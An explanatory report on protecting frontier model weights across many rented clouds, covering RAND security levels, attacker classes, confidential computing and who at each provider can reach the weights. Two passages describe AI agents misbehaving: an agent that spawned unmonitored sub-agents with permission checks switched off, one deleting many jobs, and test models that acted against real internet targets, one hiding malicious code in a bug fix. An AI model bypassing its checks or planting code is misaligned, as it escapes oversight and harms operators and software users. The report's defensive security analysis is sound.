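# Protecting frontier model weights when deployment spans many third-party clouds

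## The weights, the clouds that hold them and the basic protections

The weights of an AI model are the numbers set during training, and they hold nearly everything the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights, the model's architecture (the order and layout of the calculations that use them) and enough suitable hardware can run the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and several other companies sell access to their most capable models, called frontier models, but keep the weights secret. They run these models largely in data centres that belong to other firms, so the weights are stored on machines they do not control.

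The weights of a model with one trillion parameters (the numbers it has learned), stored at two bytes each, take up 2 terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. That parameter count is realistic, since *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a white paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on running models inside protected hardware, puts the largest models of the time at hundreds of billions to a few trillion parameters.

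### Why a copy is worth more than access

A customer of the service sends prompts and receives answers, while the model owner meters the traffic, refuses some requests and can close the account. None of these controls applies to a stolen copy, which the owner cannot take back. In *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, elsiejang1 points out that someone who has the weights can run the model without restrictions, remove its safety measures and train it further for harmful purposes.

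The thief also avoids the cost of developing the model. Anthropic spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure for research and future models in the first half of 2026, against $2.4 billion to serve its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, an article on the company's share prospectus. The larger sum covers failed experiments and more than one model, so it is not the cost of a single set of weights. Running one copy of the 2-terabyte model takes a few dozen accelerators (the chips that do most of a model's computation), far fewer than a training cluster has. How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them, and RAND, an American research organisation, grades protection on that basis from SL1 to SL5.

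Weight theft means copying the weight files or reading the weights out of a machine's memory. It differs from distillation, in which a rival sends a closed model many prompts and trains an imitation on the answers. Distillation goes through the ordinary customer interface, so the defences against it are mostly account limits and detection of suspicious traffic. Weight theft is not a concern for models whose owners publish the weights.

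### Why every serving machine needs readable weights

Running a trained model to get answers is called inference. The machine turns the prompt into numbers and passes them through the layers of the network, multiplying them by the weights at each layer, mostly in large matrix multiplications. The processor needs the unencrypted weights to do this. Homomorphic encryption allows calculation on data without decrypting it, but Pattern Labs and Anthropic judged in June 2025 that it was not yet mature enough for the scale and speed of AI inference.

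So each group of machines that serves the model needs all 2 terabytes in readable form. A single accelerator generally doesn't have enough memory for that. Amazon links 64 of its Trainium2 chips into a unit with about 6 terabytes of shared memory, according to Converge Digest's *What We Know About Anthropic’s Infrastructure Commitments So Far*, a trade-press round-up from June 2026. That is roughly 94 gigabytes per chip, so the example model would need at least 22 chips, not counting the memory for users' conversations.

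Each additional group of chips that serves the model holds another copy of the weights. In April 2026 Anthropic reported that it used over one million Trainium2 chips to train and serve its Claude models. If one in ten of those chips served a model of the example's size, with one copy per 64-chip unit, Amazon's data centres alone would hold about 1,560 copies. The true number is not public and could be several times higher or lower, but either way the owner has many copies to protect.

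### The parties and the hosting arrangements

Pattern Labs and Anthropic distinguish three parties to an inference computation:

- The model owner trained the model, or in some cases adapted an existing one with its own data. It wants to keep the weights and architecture from everyone else.
- The data owner is the user, who wants the same secrecy for prompts and answers.
- The service provider runs the machines, and wants to be able to assure the other two that it cannot see either.

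The chip vendor is a fourth party. It does not help run the service day to day, but it designs the hardware that isolates programs from one another and builds in the keys that a chip uses to prove it is genuine.

One company can fill several of these roles. Google designs its TPU accelerators, runs a cloud and trains its own frontier models. Amazon designs Trainium and runs AWS, the largest cloud. Chips are also becoming less closely tied to their designers' clouds. Parekh (2026) reported in *AI* that Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer TPUs in October 2026. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its main cloud suppliers are also its competitors and may "gain insight" into how its business runs, according to Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. The warning concerns business plans and computing needs, but the same suppliers also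 run the machines that hold the weights.

Model owners use two main hosting arrangements. In the first, the owner rents virtual machines, accelerators, private networks, storage and a service for holding encryption keys from a cloud provider, then installs its own software to serve the model. In the second, the provider sells access to the model through its own service, such as Amazon Bedrock, Google's Vertex AI or Microsoft's Foundry, and customers call the provider's interface. By Anthropic's count, more than 100,000 customers were running Claude on Bedrock in April 2026. The arrangements differ in whose software handles the weights once a machine has decrypted them. An owner that rents infrastructure can choose that software, but when the provider runs the service, some of the provider's own programs may handle the decrypted weights.

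Customers cannot always tell from the bill which arrangement applies. In the same announcement, Anthropic promised a "Claude Platform on AWS", which gives customers Anthropic's own platform through their existing AWS account. Amazon also sells Claude models on Bedrock.

A model can also run in the customer's own data centre. NVIDIA has published a reference design in which a model vendor delivers encrypted weights there, and the machines can decrypt them only inside protected hardware. Because the customer physically possesses the machines, the vendor relies on that hardware even more heavily than it would with a large cloud.

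### Where frontier models run in late 2026

Anthropic's spread is the better documented, because the company published its prospectus in October 2026. In April, Anthropic (2026) stated that it trained and ran Claude on AWS Trainium, Google TPUs and NVIDIA GPUs, and offered the models on AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure. Forlini reported that by October it had added AMD GPUs and built software that assigns work to different chips across the clouds. This flexibility lowers costs and reduces dependence on any one supplier. It also creates a security risk, because a model can run only where its weights are, so an owner that wants to shift traffic quickly has a reason to keep copies ready in many places.

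Amazon, Google and Microsoft are the largest hosts, and the Amazon agreement alone secures up to 5 gigawatts of capacity. The newer hosts are more varied and include SpaceX, which develops rival AI models. Willison (2026) quotes SpaceX's filing, under which Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for capacity in the Colossus and Colossus II data centres, and either side may end the agreement on 90 days' notice. *Anthropic signs $45B compute deal with Britain's Nscale* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a six-year rental at a campus in West Virginia. Three weeks earlier, *Anthropic signs a $10bn compute deal with a week-old cloud startup* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported a six-year contract with Volta, a cloud company that had just launched. Kahn also mentions Lambda, and Converge Digest lists CoreWeave.

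Anthropic is also commissioning sites for its own use. Anthropic (2025) announced custom-built data centres in Texas and New York with Fluidstack, and the prospectus sets out a wider programme called Anthropic Direct. Under that programme, according to Forlini, outside partners still secure the land, power and buildings and manage the data centres, while Anthropic leases the computing capacity. A purpose-built site has no other tenants, but the outside partners' staff are still there.

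That makes at least nine outside companies. A contract does not prove that weights are already on a given machine, because some of this capacity will open only in later years and some is for training or research. But training also puts weights on the machines, and a partly trained frontier model may already be worth stealing.

OpenAI has published no such filing, so the rough picture of its hosting comes from suppliers, announcements and the press. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026), an unofficial tally of contracts, attributes about $300 billion to Oracle and $250 billion to Microsoft's Azure, with Amazon as another large supplier. OpenAI is diversifying its chips in the same way as Anthropic. In October 2025 it announced deals with Broadcom and AMD to supplement its NVIDIA machines, elsiejang1 notes. Dina's *TensorWave OpenAI deal* (2026) reports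 that in November 2026 OpenAI agreed to rent 457 megawatts of AMD accelerators over six years from TensorWave, a smaller cloud company. OpenAI may add Google's chips too, but the evidence for that is thinner because The Information's *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips* relies on one unnamed person.

OpenAI has also widened its sales channels. On 1 December 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that developers could build with its frontier models on Amazon Bedrock, where its models had been running for less than six months. It had said in October that it would offer them through Google Cloud too, according to the Russian trade-press report *OpenAI собралась закупать ИИ-чипы Google, чтобы меньше зависеть от Nvidia* (ServerNews, 2026). Anthropic's claim in April that Claude was the only frontier model on all three of the largest clouds is therefore probably out of date.

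Not every such deal moves weights. *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026) describes new OpenAI offers on the online marketplaces of three clouds, but a customer can buy ChatGPT through a cloud's marketplace without the model running on that cloud's machines. Anyone listing the places that hold a copy of the weights has to find out where inference takes place, which sales announcements often leave out.

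Most of the sites with a published location are in the United States, but companies and governments are planning more abroad. Anthropic announced that its agreement with Amazon includes more inference capacity in Asia and Europe, whereas the vast majority of the TPU capacity it ordered in April will be in the United States. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also promotes the export of complete packages of chips, models and software to allied countries, and Executive Order 14320 put that aim into effect. elsiejang1 expects this to lead to data centres in partner countries run by American cloud firms, where local employees, site operators or the host state could pose additional threats.

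The author concludes from this that weights are only as secure as the least secure chip or data centre that runs them. This holds for any single model that runs at every site. An owner can reduce the risk by keeping its most sensitive model at a few well-protected sites and sending older or weaker models to the rest, but it then gives up some of the flexibility that led it to use so many suppliers.

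### Data at rest, in transit and in use

On any of these sites, the 2-terabyte file passes through three states. It is at rest when it is in the provider's storage. Encryption protects it well there, since a thief who steals the disk can't read the file without the key. Every stored copy needs this protection. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give insecure backups as an example of how the weights can leak without any failure in the serving system. The file is in transit when it crosses a network to a group of serving machines, and encrypting the connection protects it on the way.

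The weights are in use once the machine has decrypted them and loaded them into memory, where a busy service keeps them around the clock. Ordinary encryption doesn't protect them there, and several layers of software can reach the memory: the operating system, the hypervisor (the provider's program that divides one physical server into several virtual machines) and the provider's administrative tools. An employee with the right privileges, or an intruder who takes over one of those layers, can read the weights. According to elsiejang1, attackers turned to data in use as encryption at rest and in transit became standard.

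### TEEs, attestation and key management

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area designed so that the operating system and the hypervisor cannot read its memory. It also disables debugging functions that would let an operator watch or alter the program inside. Confidential computing means processing data inside a TEE.

Attestation lets a model owner check remotely whether a machine has a TEE and which program is running in it. The hardware computes a cryptographic hash (a short fingerprint) of the code it has loaded and signs a statement containing that hash. The owner then verifies the signature and compares the hash with the one it expects.

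A key management system (KMS) holds encryption keys and controls which requests may use them. The owner can set a policy that allows the KMS to decrypt the weights, or release their key, only when a request includes a valid attestation from approved code inside a TEE.

NVIDIA's design for customers' premises combines the three in sequence. The weights arrive encrypted, the machine produces its attestation, a key-release service checks it, and only then can the protected program read the weights. Until then, the provider stores and carries 2 terabytes of ciphertext. Afterwards, the decrypted weights exist only in protected memory, as long as the hardware isolates that memory properly, the attestation check is strict, and nobody else can change the key's policy.

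## Choosing a security level: who might try to steal the weights

A model owner that encrypts its weights, checks attestations and controls the keys still has to decide which attackers these measures should stop. Each of RAND's five security levels is meant to stop one class of attacker. Nevo, Lahav and colleagues (2024) drew up the scale in *Securing AI Model Weights* after interviewing 32 experts, including 14 senior employees of frontier AI companies and six government specialists in information security.

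### Five classes of attacker

RAND (2024) classifies attacks by operational capacity (OC), meaning the people, skill, time, money and existing access behind a single operation. One group's operations can therefore fall into different classes. A capable hacker group's low-effort attack counts as OC2, but the same group may mount an OC3 operation against a target it cares about.

| Class | People and time | Budget up to | Existing tools and access | Level meant to stop it |
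|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | SL1 |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | SL2 |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure; insiders have fewer resources but much more access | SL3 |
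| OC4: standard operations by leading institutions, mostly states | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations, one year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover, interception of communications | SL4 |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with knowledge years ahead of the public state of the art, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | SL5 |

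The leading states can each run an OC4 operation more than 100 times a year. They reserve OC5 operations for a handful of targets.

OC3 is the most mixed class, with criminal hacker groups, well-funded terrorist organisations, industrial spies and disgruntled employees. RAND grouped insiders with outside gangs because stopping either takes about the same investment, though only some of the measures are the same. RAND considered insiders at the company that owns the model. When that company rents its machines, an administrator at the service provider may have access that is just as useful for stealing the weights.

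RAND words its definition of SL5, the highest level, more cautiously than the others. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely" thwart the attackers specified for its level, but SL5 requires only a plausible claim that the system thwarts most of them.

### How RAND rated the attacks

Nevo and colleagues listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights, in nine categories: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, bypassing the main security system, AI-specific attacks, unusual routes to data or networks (such as wiretaps), physical access, supply-chain attacks, and human intelligence (such as bribery). They kept a vector if they found evidence of its use in a real attack or, failing that, if enough of the experts vouched for it.

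The experts then scored how likely a single operation in each class was to succeed with each attack vector, using a scale from 1 to 5 on which each score covers a range of 20 percentage points. The researchers first placed each defence in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 for the vector it blocks, then adjusted the placements in further rounds with the experts.

Three of the vectors bear closely on rented machines. Converted into percentages, Nevo and colleagues gave these chances of success:

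| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finding an additional, less secure copy | 20–40% | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Bribery and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Penetrating physical hardware security | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% |

With so many copies in service, even an amateur has some chance of finding a neglected one. Renting from a cloud provider also adds its staff to the people an attacker could bribe, and the bribery scores rise sharply at OC3, well below the levels that involve states.

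Penetrating hardware matters because a TEE is meant to stay secure even when someone else controls the building. Side channels (information that leaks through timing, power use or similar traces) received the same scores as hardware penetration. Both are among nine vectors that the experts rated at 1 for every class up to OC3 but higher for states, though RAND's text gives the number as eight in one place and about a dozen in another. Based on these ratings, an owner aiming for SL3 can postpone defending against these nine, while one aiming for SL4 has to deal with nearly all of them.

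Each percentage is the estimated chance that an attack brings the thief closer to the weights, not that it completes the theft. The experts assumed that the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, except that where a vector consists of defeating a particular defence, they assumed the defence was in place. The scores are rough averages. The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking but differed widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and side channels, where rented machines add most of their risk.

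### What the levels ask of a cloud

SL1 consists of basic precautions, many of which come with any modern cloud. At SL2, good industry practice applies everywhere, all encryption keys stay in a key management system, and the owner must track every copy of the weights. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND considered one of the biggest remaining risks at that level.

At SL3 the owner has to assume that an attacker already has unexpected access, and needs two independent layers of defence, each of which should hold if the other fails completely. Other organisations may not share the machines that store weights, and the cloud network must be reserved for sensitive data, such as Amazon's GovCloud instead of standard AWS. No third-party service may have access to the weights. This rule is hard to reconcile with a provider serving the model through its own platform, if the provider's software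 handles the decrypted weights.

SL4 calls for four independent layers, and the critical ones must rely on hardware because RAND no longer trusts software guarantees at this level. The owner must store the weights in physically separate setups with tightly managed connections. RAND suspected that standard cloud service could not meet these storage rules, though a more "boutique" service might. It ruled out any cloud that does not give the owner's hardware at least its own room.

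SL5 doubles the number of layers again, to eight. It allows weights only in a completely isolated network or inside special devices that run the model but cannot output the weights. RAND knew of no such devices in 2024.

Strength in one area does not make up for weakness in another. A TEE does not protect an unencrypted backup, and guards at a building cannot stop someone from logging in remotely with a stolen administrator's password.

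### Confidential computing at SL4

RAND includes confidential computing in SL4, with three conditions:

- The TEE protects against physical attacks.
- A key generated inside the TEE encrypts the weights, and that key is stored only inside the TEE.
- The TEE runs only prespecified, audited and signed code. The code decrypts the weights, runs inference and outputs only the model's response. It cannot output the weights, the key or anything else that the model did not directly produce.

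The experts disagreed about much of SL4 and SL5 but overwhelmingly supported confidential computing, which protects the weights during use and reduces the amount of software and the number of people an owner has to trust. RAND expected a correct implementation to be a major improvement and thought it feasible in the near term. It listed confidential computing among its urgent priorities for all frontier companies, but warned that it would be harder to carry out than the others.

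In mid-2024, RAND called confidential computing on GPUs "nascent" and possibly unfit for production, and noted that existing GPU versions did not protect against physical attacks. SL4 therefore requires it only "when available". A product labeled "confidential computing" meets the SL4 conditions only if it also withstands an attacker who can open the server.

Read literally, RAND's condition on the key rules out NVIDIA's reference design, where the key-release service sits outside the TEE and the key therefore exists in at least two places. The condition is also hard to meet with hundreds of serving units, because a key that never leaves one TEE cannot unlock the same encrypted file in another. The owner would have to encrypt the weights separately for each unit, or relax the rule and let one TEE pass the key to the next.

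### Picking a target

RAND does not assign a level to any particular model. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study of how to protect research know-how, treats the scale as a description of what an organisation would probably need to protect a certain asset from a certain class of attacker. The organisation still has to choose the asset and the attacker, and it can choose different levels for different assets, such as level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its research ideas. By the same logic, it can hold its newest model to a higher level than last year's.

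Choosing a security level starts with the harm a stolen copy would enable. RAND suggests asking whether the model's capabilities threaten national security or competitiveness, and whether people can already get similar capabilities elsewhere. If anyone can download an equally capable model, stealing this one enables little additional harm.

The owner then has to ask who would want the model enough to pay for an operation to steal it. FAI's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) lists capable states and sophisticated insiders among the threats to data centres that train frontier models, and predicts that the threat will grow as the models improve. In *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), a draft from an industry task force, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues expect states to have strong incentives to acquire models that can automate AI research. Most of these attackers could afford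 to run a stolen model, since even a group with an OC3 budget could probably rent the few dozen accelerators needed.

How long the model must stay secret also matters. A commercial lead may last only months, but a model that can help someone make a weapon stays dangerous after it stops being competitive. States can be a threat even when the model needs to stay secret only briefly. RAND describes an OC5 operation as taking years, but a state may already have access to the provider or the chip supplier from earlier work. RAND also notes that such attackers reuse their tools, so each further operation takes far fewer resources than the first. In 2024 RAND estimated that the measures needed against the strongest attackers might take about five years to develop and deploy, so an owner has to choose a security level for models it has not yet trained.

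If the 2-terabyte model is useful mainly for office work, and its owner expects a rival to publish something as good within six months, industrial spies are the most likely thieves and SL3 is a reasonable target. If tests show that the model gives real help to someone making a biological weapon, terrorist groups become a concern too. They also belong to OC3, so the level may stay the same, but the protection has to last for years. If the model can do most of the work of an AI research team, a leading state has reason to make stealing it a top priority, and only SL5 is meant to protect against that.

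### Small groups or states

There is a serious case for choosing a security level based on the threat from small criminal and terrorist groups. A powerful state already has weapons programmes, skilled hackers and usually some AI developers of its own, so a stolen model may add only modestly to the damage it can do. A small group could gain an ability it could not get any other way. SL3 protects against such groups, and a company can reach it without giving up large clouds. Costs rise steeply beyond SL3, and RAND's experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow down a company's work.

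Some corporate policies have fallen short of even that standard. In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo criticises Google DeepMind's policy, as it stood in 2025, for planning only SL2 for models that would substantially increase someone's ability to cause mass casualties. By RAND's definitions, SL2 is not designed to stop a well-resourced terrorist organisation. Nevo also faults OpenAI's policy at the time for committing to no concrete security measures at a comparable threshold.

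Nevo, who led the RAND study, wants the country to be able to defend against states as well. He does not expect the market to produce enough protection, because a company bears only part of the harm if someone steals or tampers with its model, and it may fall behind its competitors if it spends heavily on security and they don't. AI models will also increasingly help attackers with fewer resources. An operation that took 100 specialists in 2024 may later take ten, so an owner that planned only for gangs could face attacks it had expected only from states.

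A state that steals the weights may also fail to keep them secure. If its copy leaks, the small groups get the model anyway, and the original owner can do nothing to stop them. This weakens the argument for stopping at SL3 when a model could help someone kill large numbers of people. It matters less for a model whose theft would mainly cost its owner money.

As a compromise, Nevo proposes developing the tools for SL5 now and deciding later whether to deploy them. This avoids the full cost of SL5 for models that may not need it, but some of the preparation, such as new hardware and secure buildings, takes years and tens of billions of dollars. The plan also leaves open what to do with a dangerous model that arrives before the tools are ready.

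### Whether any system can keep out a determined state

Some experts RAND consulted believed that no system could ever seriously hinder an OC5 operation, while others thought the SL3 measures were enough against any attacker. The pessimists can point to a long record of breaches at organisations that had invested heavily in security, including American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report that found neither existing data centres nor the AI companies secure enough to stop states from stealing weights. A deployed model is also hard to guard because the machines that hold its decrypted weights answer requests from the internet.

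Defenders of the levels can reply that a level means a low chance of successful theft over a stated period, not immunity. RAND's definitions suggest this reading by using the words "likely" and "most", but they give neither a percentage nor a period, so an owner has to choose both. For example, an owner might accept at most a 20 percent chance that one top-priority operation obtains the weights within two years.

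Such a target is easy to misread because the total risk grows with time and with the number of attackers. If the risk is constant, a 20 percent chance of theft over two years is about 11 percent a year and 43 percent over five years. If two states try independently, each with a 20 percent chance of success over two years, there is a 36 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Still, a system that will probably fail within a decade can be good enough for a model that needs protection for two years.

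It is harder to know how often such attacks succeed. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Failed attempts seldom become public either, so nobody outside a few agencies can calculate a success rate. A figure like 20 percent rests on expert judgement, and the experts disagreed most about the strongest attackers. The reply rebuts the claim that SL5 is meaningless, but it does not show that anyone has reached SL5.

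In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, but by August 2026 its position had changed. According to RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026), purpose-built SL5 facilities for running trained models can be built with proven technologies. They would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access. So far they are only a design, and RAND recommends detailed engineering and prototypes as the next step. It recommends the facilities for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, a much narrower set of uses than the commercial traffic that frontier models now handle on rented clouds.

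## Mapping who can reach the weights at each provider

After deciding which attackers to stop, a model's owner still has to find out who could give them access to the weights. On rented machines, that list is long and differs by provider. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a July 2026 draft from NIST, the US standards agency, offers a starting point. It compares AI data centres with supercomputers, for which NIST already had security guidance.

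The draft covers the computing environment's machines, storage, management systems and outside entry points. It leaves the building, power and cooling equipment, supply chain and operating staff to a separate project, though it describes some threats from suppliers and insiders. An owner that treated it as a complete checklist would miss several important routes to the weights on rented machines.

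| Layer | Who usually controls it | What that control gives |
|---|---|---|
| Building and server | Provider, sometimes with a separate site operator | Hands-on access to memory, disks and cables |
| Management controllers and firmware | Provider, running code from server and chip makers | Control of a machine from beneath its operating system |
| Hypervisor | Provider | The memory of any virtual machine that is not a TEE |
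| Control plane | Provider and the owner's own administrators | Power to copy disks, start machines and change access rules |
| Storage | Provider runs it, owner sets permissions | The stored weight files, encrypted or not |
| Network | Provider | Traffic between machines and sites, and the route out |

Staff and suppliers have access at every one of these layers.

### From the building to the hypervisor

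Guo and Tomlinson report that hardware in AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, so technicians always have a legitimate reason to open servers and swap parts. In an ordinary server room, opening a machine would attract attention. A disk that a technician removes may contain readable weights if the serving software keeps a decrypted copy on it to load the model faster. Someone with enough time at a running server can also attack its memory, and researchers have used physical access to defeat some TEEs.

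Most servers also contain a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair the machine remotely. The BMC works independently of the main operating system and can install firmware, the low-level software built into components, and control how the server starts up. An intruder who takes over the BMC may therefore be able to plant code that the owner's security software cannot detect. Malicious firmware can also survive reinstalling the operating system and replacing the disk. Guo and Tomlinson cite known weaknesses in these controllers, including insecure interfaces that allowed full remote access, and count firmware tampering among the most significant threats to AI data centres.

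That persistence is a particular problem where providers rent out whole physical servers, an arrangement called bare metal. The tenant fully controls the server and may be able to alter its firmware before handing it back, and the next tenant could be a model owner. If the provider does not properly clear an accelerator's memory between customers, the next customer may also be able to read the data left there. In the running example, a 2-terabyte model spread evenly over 64 chips puts about 31 gigabytes on each, so one badly cleared chip would expose less than 2 percent of the weights.

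The hypervisor can read the memory of an ordinary virtual machine, and the weights normally pass through that memory on their way to the accelerators. The provider's engineers who maintain the hypervisor can exploit this, as can other customers on the same server who break out of their own virtual machines. Renting entire servers, which SL3 requires for storing weights anyway, removes the other customers but not the engineers. Amazon designed its Nitro System, the hardware and hypervisor under its virtual machines, to have no login through which staff could read customers' data. This restrains individual employees but offers less protection against Amazon as a company, which writes the software and distributes the updates.

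### Control plane, storage and network

Someone who controls the control plane does not need physical access to a server to reach the weights. An administrator's login may be enough to copy a storage volume, start a new machine with permission to read the weights, or edit the policy on a decryption key. The owner's administrators use the control plane every day, so stealing a password from the owner can be as damaging as stealing one from the provider. Guo and Tomlinson place identity management, monitoring and auditing in the same management zone as machine configuration tools. An intruder who takes over that zone may be able to tamper with the records that would reveal the theft.

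Model owners can make their own cloud accounts harder to abuse. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the security blog ai.rud.is's summary of a 186-page document, Anthropic requires two people to approve access to weights, makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour, and rejects privileged operations from unapproved locations. These controls do less against a provider's engineer, who can use the provider's internal tools instead of the customer's interface.

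Storage in an AI data centre has several tiers. The main copy of a model usually sits in object storage, a large and fairly cheap pool of files, and the serving system copies it to faster disks closer to the accelerators. Each tier can have its own permissions and backups. Training adds more copies, because the system frequently saves the partly trained model so that it can resume after a failure. The size of a transfer does not always reveal a theft. Guo and Tomlinson describe dedicated machines that move large volumes of data between internal and external storage, on which a 2-terabyte transfer may look routine.

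The internal network is faster than an ordinary one and in some respects more exposed. Many AI clusters use remote direct memory access, which lets one machine read or write another's memory without involving its operating system. This saves time but bypasses the operating system's checks, so an intruder on one machine in a badly configured cluster could read memory on another. Companies that train a model across several data centres add long-distance links. Microsoft connects some of its sites with dedicated fibre, and Guo and Tomlinson warn that attackers could intercept or alter traffic between sites. The owner therefore has to encrypt internal traffic too.

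### Staff, software agents and suppliers

Different people often have physical and administrative access to a provider's machines. A technician may be able to remove a disk but have no login, while an engineer in another country may have a login but never enter the building. A model owner that counts only the people with permission to use the weights will miss both. It needs to count everyone who can reach the machines either way, including contractors and employees who can request temporary access.

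Guo and Tomlinson include AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, among the potential insiders at a data centre. ai.rud.is describes a case at Anthropic in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started further agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic was not monitoring these agents and learned of them only because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the agents from skipping the checks. There is no sign that the agents accessed any weights, but they would not have appeared on a list of employees with access to that cluster.

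Suppliers can get into a machine before the owner of the weights rents it. Guo and Tomlinson describe the hardware supply chain for AI as concentrated and poorly secured, partly because demand has shortened development cycles. A state could tamper with servers, accelerators or network equipment on their way to the data centre. Attacking through software suppliers takes fewer resources. In December 2022 attackers planted a malicious package called torchtriton among the dependencies of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning framework. Two years later a criminal group called NullBulge poisoned code on GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share software and models.

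Attacks of this kind may soon take less human effort. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute ran one test 122 times on several models, with their usual safeguards removed and internet access allowed. In ten of the runs, a model acted against real targets on the internet, according to ai.rud.is. In the most serious case, a model tried to hide malicious code in a genuine bug fix for an open-source project.

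A compromised library can do harm even if the provider's defences are perfect. If the owner builds it into the approved serving program, the malicious code runs inside the TEE alongside the decrypted weights, and attestation still succeeds because the program is the one the owner approved.

### What each additional provider adds

The owner of the weights has to map who can reach them separately at each provider, because each has its own technicians, administrators, contractors and internal tools, and may be subject to another country's laws. A court or security service in the host country may be able to order a local company to cooperate and forbid it to tell the customer. Keeping the encryption keys outside that country protects copies stored there, but not a model being served there.

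New types of chip also add software. NVIDIA's accelerators use the CUDA software platform and AMD's use ROCm, while Google's and Amazon's chips need their own drivers and tools. Each set of software has its own flaws and schedule for fixing them. The chips also differ in how well they can shield weights from the host machine, so the same model may have strong protection in one data centre and much less in another. According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic expects theft to become harder to prevent, partly because new computing capacity is coming online at providers whose security is unevenly mature.

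A thief needs only one copy, so the number of sites matters even when all of them are well run. The following figures are invented. Suppose that each of 20 sites has a 1 percent chance per year of losing the weights and that what happens at one site has no bearing on the others. The chance that at least one site loses them within a year is

1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 18 percent.

Over three years it is about 45 percent.

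Now suppose that one of the 20 sites is weak, with a 10 percent chance per year, and the others stay at 1 percent. The total rises to about 26 percent. The owner could bring it back to 18 percent by raising the weak site to the standard of the rest. Halving the risk at the other 19 sites would achieve almost exactly the same result, but would probably cost far more. Dropping the weak site would lower the total to about 17 percent.

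These numbers also qualify the common claim that weights are only as secure as the weakest site. The claim fits an attacker who compares all the sites and targets the easiest one. When many attackers try different sites, or when mistakes happen at random, the risks add up, and the total is higher than the risk at the weakest site alone.

But the sites are not really independent. Several clouds buy the same NVIDIA accelerators and install the same drivers, and the owner probably runs much of the same serving software everywhere. If each site's 1 percent risk came entirely from one shared flaw, the chance of a theft somewhere would be 1 percent, not 18, but all 20 sites would be vulnerable at once, and the owner would have no safe host to move the model to while fixing it. If 1 percent is the right figure for each site, 18 percent is close to the highest possible chance of a theft somewhere.

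An owner is more likely to estimate the risk at each site from local causes, such as its guards and administrators, and leave out shared ones. Say a shared supplier adds a separate 2 percent chance per year of exposing every site. The total risk for 20 ordinary sites is then about 20 percent. Cutting back to five sites lowers it to about 7 percent, but it can't fall below 2 percent while the owner uses that supplier. Shared software therefore needs stricter checks than anything specific to one site.

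Dependence can also come from the attacker. A group that breaks into one provider learns how the owner's software works and can use that knowledge at the next. The chance of a break-in at the remaining sites would then be higher than 1 percent.

### Whether a provider's staff count as insiders

A public dispute about Anthropic shows how much can depend on who is listed as able to reach the weights. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, and its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is a set of protections that includes security for weights. The dispute concerned *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), which took effect on 14 May 2025.

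That version excluded more insiders from the attackers that ASL-3 was meant to stop. Earlier text had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised ones. Anthropic described this as a minor revision to a footnote. It gives its reasons in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). For chemical and biological weapons, the company was mainly worried about many people using an unguarded model, which it thought more likely to result from a trick that defeats the model's safeguards than from theft. It added that the few employees capable of stealing the model did not significantly affect the risk. For automated AI research, its main concern was sabotage by the AI systems themselves.

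Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, challenged the company in November 2025. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* (2025), he argued as follows:

1. The policy promised strong protection against most attackers and explicitly included corporate espionage teams.
2. Claude was available in many Amazon and Google cloud regions and had just become available through Microsoft, so its weights were probably in many of these companies' ordinary data centres.
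3. If a senior executive at one of the three approved a theft, the company's team would have almost unlimited physical access to the machines. The same company would control the entry logs and network settings that Anthropic might use to notice.
4. A competent team with that access could extract the weights from a running machine without much difficulty.

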